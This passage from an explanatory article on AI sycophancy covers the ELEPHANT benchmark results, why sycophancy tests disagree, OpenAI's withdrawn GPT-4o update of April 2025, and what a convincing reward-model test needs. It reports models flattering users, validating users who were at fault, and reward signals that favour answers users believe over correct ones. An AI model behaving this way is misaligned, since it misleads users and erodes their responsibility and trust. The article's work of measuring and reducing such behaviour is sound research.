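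When an answer is very rare, a single occurrence can also greatly change the score, and so the average over several phrasings. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, came from choosing between two responses. The researchers add one millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero, so by their definition this score means that Mistral chose response A about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. If it had chosen A once in the 500 prompts with the opposite nudge, the score would have been 2.67.

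An assistant that always says "yes" would score zero. The researchers checked for this after applying their remedy, a prompt with worked examples, and found that the models still answered both "yes" and "no". They also gave Claude Sonnet real evidence for or against a claim, and it still responded to it. Developers could use both checks after training a reward model.

### Validation of what users do

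The tests so far concern answers and opinions, but users also ask for advice about their own behaviour. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines *social sycophancy* as protecting a user's self-image too much, and measures four forms of it: validating the user's feelings or perspective, avoiding direct guidance, accepting a doubtful framing, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on.

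The prompts include 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which the community blamed the author, and 3,777 statements with questionable assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". GPT-4o labels each response, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. The score is the model's sycophancy rate minus a baseline, which is the rate in human replies for the first two sets and 50% for the third.

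To test moral consistency, the researchers took 1,591 posts in which the community had judged the poster not at fault, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. The score is the share of pairs in which the model judges the narrator not at fault in both versions. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points except for the last row.

| Measure | Average of 11 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
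|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, advice | +50 | +56 | +44 | +54 | +52 |
| Validation, author at fault | +50 | +76 | +45 | +45 | −1 |
| Accepting the framing, author at fault | +34 | +34 | +41 | +26 | −21 |
| Accepting questionable assumptions | +36 | +34 | +45 | +32 | +28 |
| Clearing both sides of a conflict | 48% | 40% | 22% | 15% | 15% |

The retold stories are similar to opinion flips, since the user changes sides while the conflict stays the same. But the community judged only the original posts, and the other person's account may leave out damaging facts, so clearing both people could sometimes be reasonable. The score also counts only one kind of inconsistency. A model that blamed every user would score zero, as would one that never gave a verdict. When Cheng and colleagues used DPO to train a small Llama model against social sycophancy, three of the four resulting models failed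 to give a verdict on most prompts, and two of those three scored zero.

Training on facts may do little for social sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues tested two Llama models that other researchers had adjusted to be more truthful. On requests for advice, the 8-billion-parameter model validated users 56 percentage points more often than people did, down from 59 before the adjustment. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap fell from 56 to 18 points, but the model accepted users' framing about as often as before.

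Assistants that validate users' actions can affect what those users do next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied such assistants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026). As Cheng and colleagues summarise the finding in *ELEPHANT*, this validation makes people less likely to take responsibility and apologise. They add that users often prefer sycophantic models. Pairs about Australia's capital would not correct a reward for validation, because a user who describes an argument with a friend has not made a claim that an answer key can settle.

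### Why the tests disagree

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in *ELEPHANT*. The model versions may explain part of the difference, since SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and *ELEPHANT* used Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the two tests also measure different things, and a model can stand by its arithmetic when a user objects and still flatter people who ask for advice.

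Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers. Of these, 44 covered open agreement with checkable claims, and only one covered subtle deference to a user's supposed ability or status. They also surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts agreed much less about which behaviours count as sycophancy, especially when a model softens its feedback or avoids criticism without openly flattering the user.

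Claims about released models are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the behaviour. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy. In the table above, GPT-5 validates users less than GPT-4o and clears both sides of a conflict less often, but it accepts users' framing and assumptions more. For readers to check such a claim, a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) would have to report each behaviour separately and say whether the training data resembled the test.

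Newer models still differ widely in sycophancy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared models' replies to personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the least sycophantic, while Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Personal conflicts tended to produce more sycophancy than workplace ones. Language models scored the replies, and each applied the six rating questions very consistently, but their ratings can still differ from what people would perceive.

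Results can also depend on how a researcher accesses the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares consumer apps with the programming interface that most researchers use. Companies commonly tune their apps for warmth and rapport, so tests run through the programming interface may not reflect how the model behaves for ordinary users.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

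In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users found excessively flattering, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the company's main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One signal involved came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses.

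A test of the main reward model alone could have missed this. Suppose a repaired reward model has $a=1$ and $b=0$, and a developer combines it with a feedback signal that has $a=0$ and $b=3$. With weights of 70% and 30%, the combined reward has $a=0.7$ and $b=0.9$, so a wrong answer that the user believes scores 0.2 points higher than the correct one. The developer has to test the full reward that the assistant will receive in training.

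Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, expert spot checks, safety evaluations and A/B tests, according to the newsletter Interconnects. In an A/B test, some users try the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI says that the automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but their instructions were to look at tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

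A/B tests are a poor check on sycophancy because they rely on user approval, which can cause it. OpenAI's evaluations also gave little attention to some common uses. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes the company as saying that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI adds that its memory feature, which carries information about a user between conversations, sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to its training and system prompts, more user testing before release, and broader evaluations.

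### What a convincing test needs

A developer who trains a reward model on examples with the user's opinion flipped should test it on topics and phrasings that never appeared in training, because new questions in a familiar template are too easy. The test should include implied opinions and conversations with several turns. The developer should also check whether the assistant becomes more sycophantic as it is optimised harder against the reward model. General benchmarks such as RewardBench can show whether the reward model has become worse at other tasks, but not whether it ignores opinions.

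Training should also work better than simpler remedies, such as deleting the user's stated opinion before the reward model scores the responses. The reward would then not depend on any opinion that was deleted, but this method would fail for implied opinions and for replies such as "Yes, you're right".

Cheng and colleagues tried rewriting users' messages to assistants in the third person. On posts whose writers were at fault, this reduced GPT-4o's excess validation from 76 to 32 points but raised its acceptance of the user's framing from 34 to 41. Telling models to be less validating made them drop validation even where it was appropriate. When they added "when it is appropriate to do so", models tended to apply the instruction to all prompts or to none.

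The table compares the sycophancy experiments in five training studies with these requirements. The column for Cheng and colleagues refers to their DPO experiment.

| Requirement | Wei and colleagues | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers edited or selected | prompts | responses | responses | prompts | responses |
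| What they trained | assistant | reward model | reward model, then assistant | assistant | assistant |
| Tests with users on both sides | no | no | no | no | yes |
| New topics or phrasings | yes | yes | no | new questions | partly |
| Implied opinions | yes | partly | no | no | yes |
| Several turns | no | no | no | no | no |
| Rising optimisation pressure on a reward model | no | no | one strength only | no | no |
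| General quality check | yes | yes | none reported | yes | yes |
| Comparison with other remedies | no | no | no | yes | yes |

None of the five studies shows whether a reward model would keep ignoring users' opinions once an assistant is optimised against it. Only Wang and colleagues optimised an assistant against a reward model they had trained, and the users in their study were always right.
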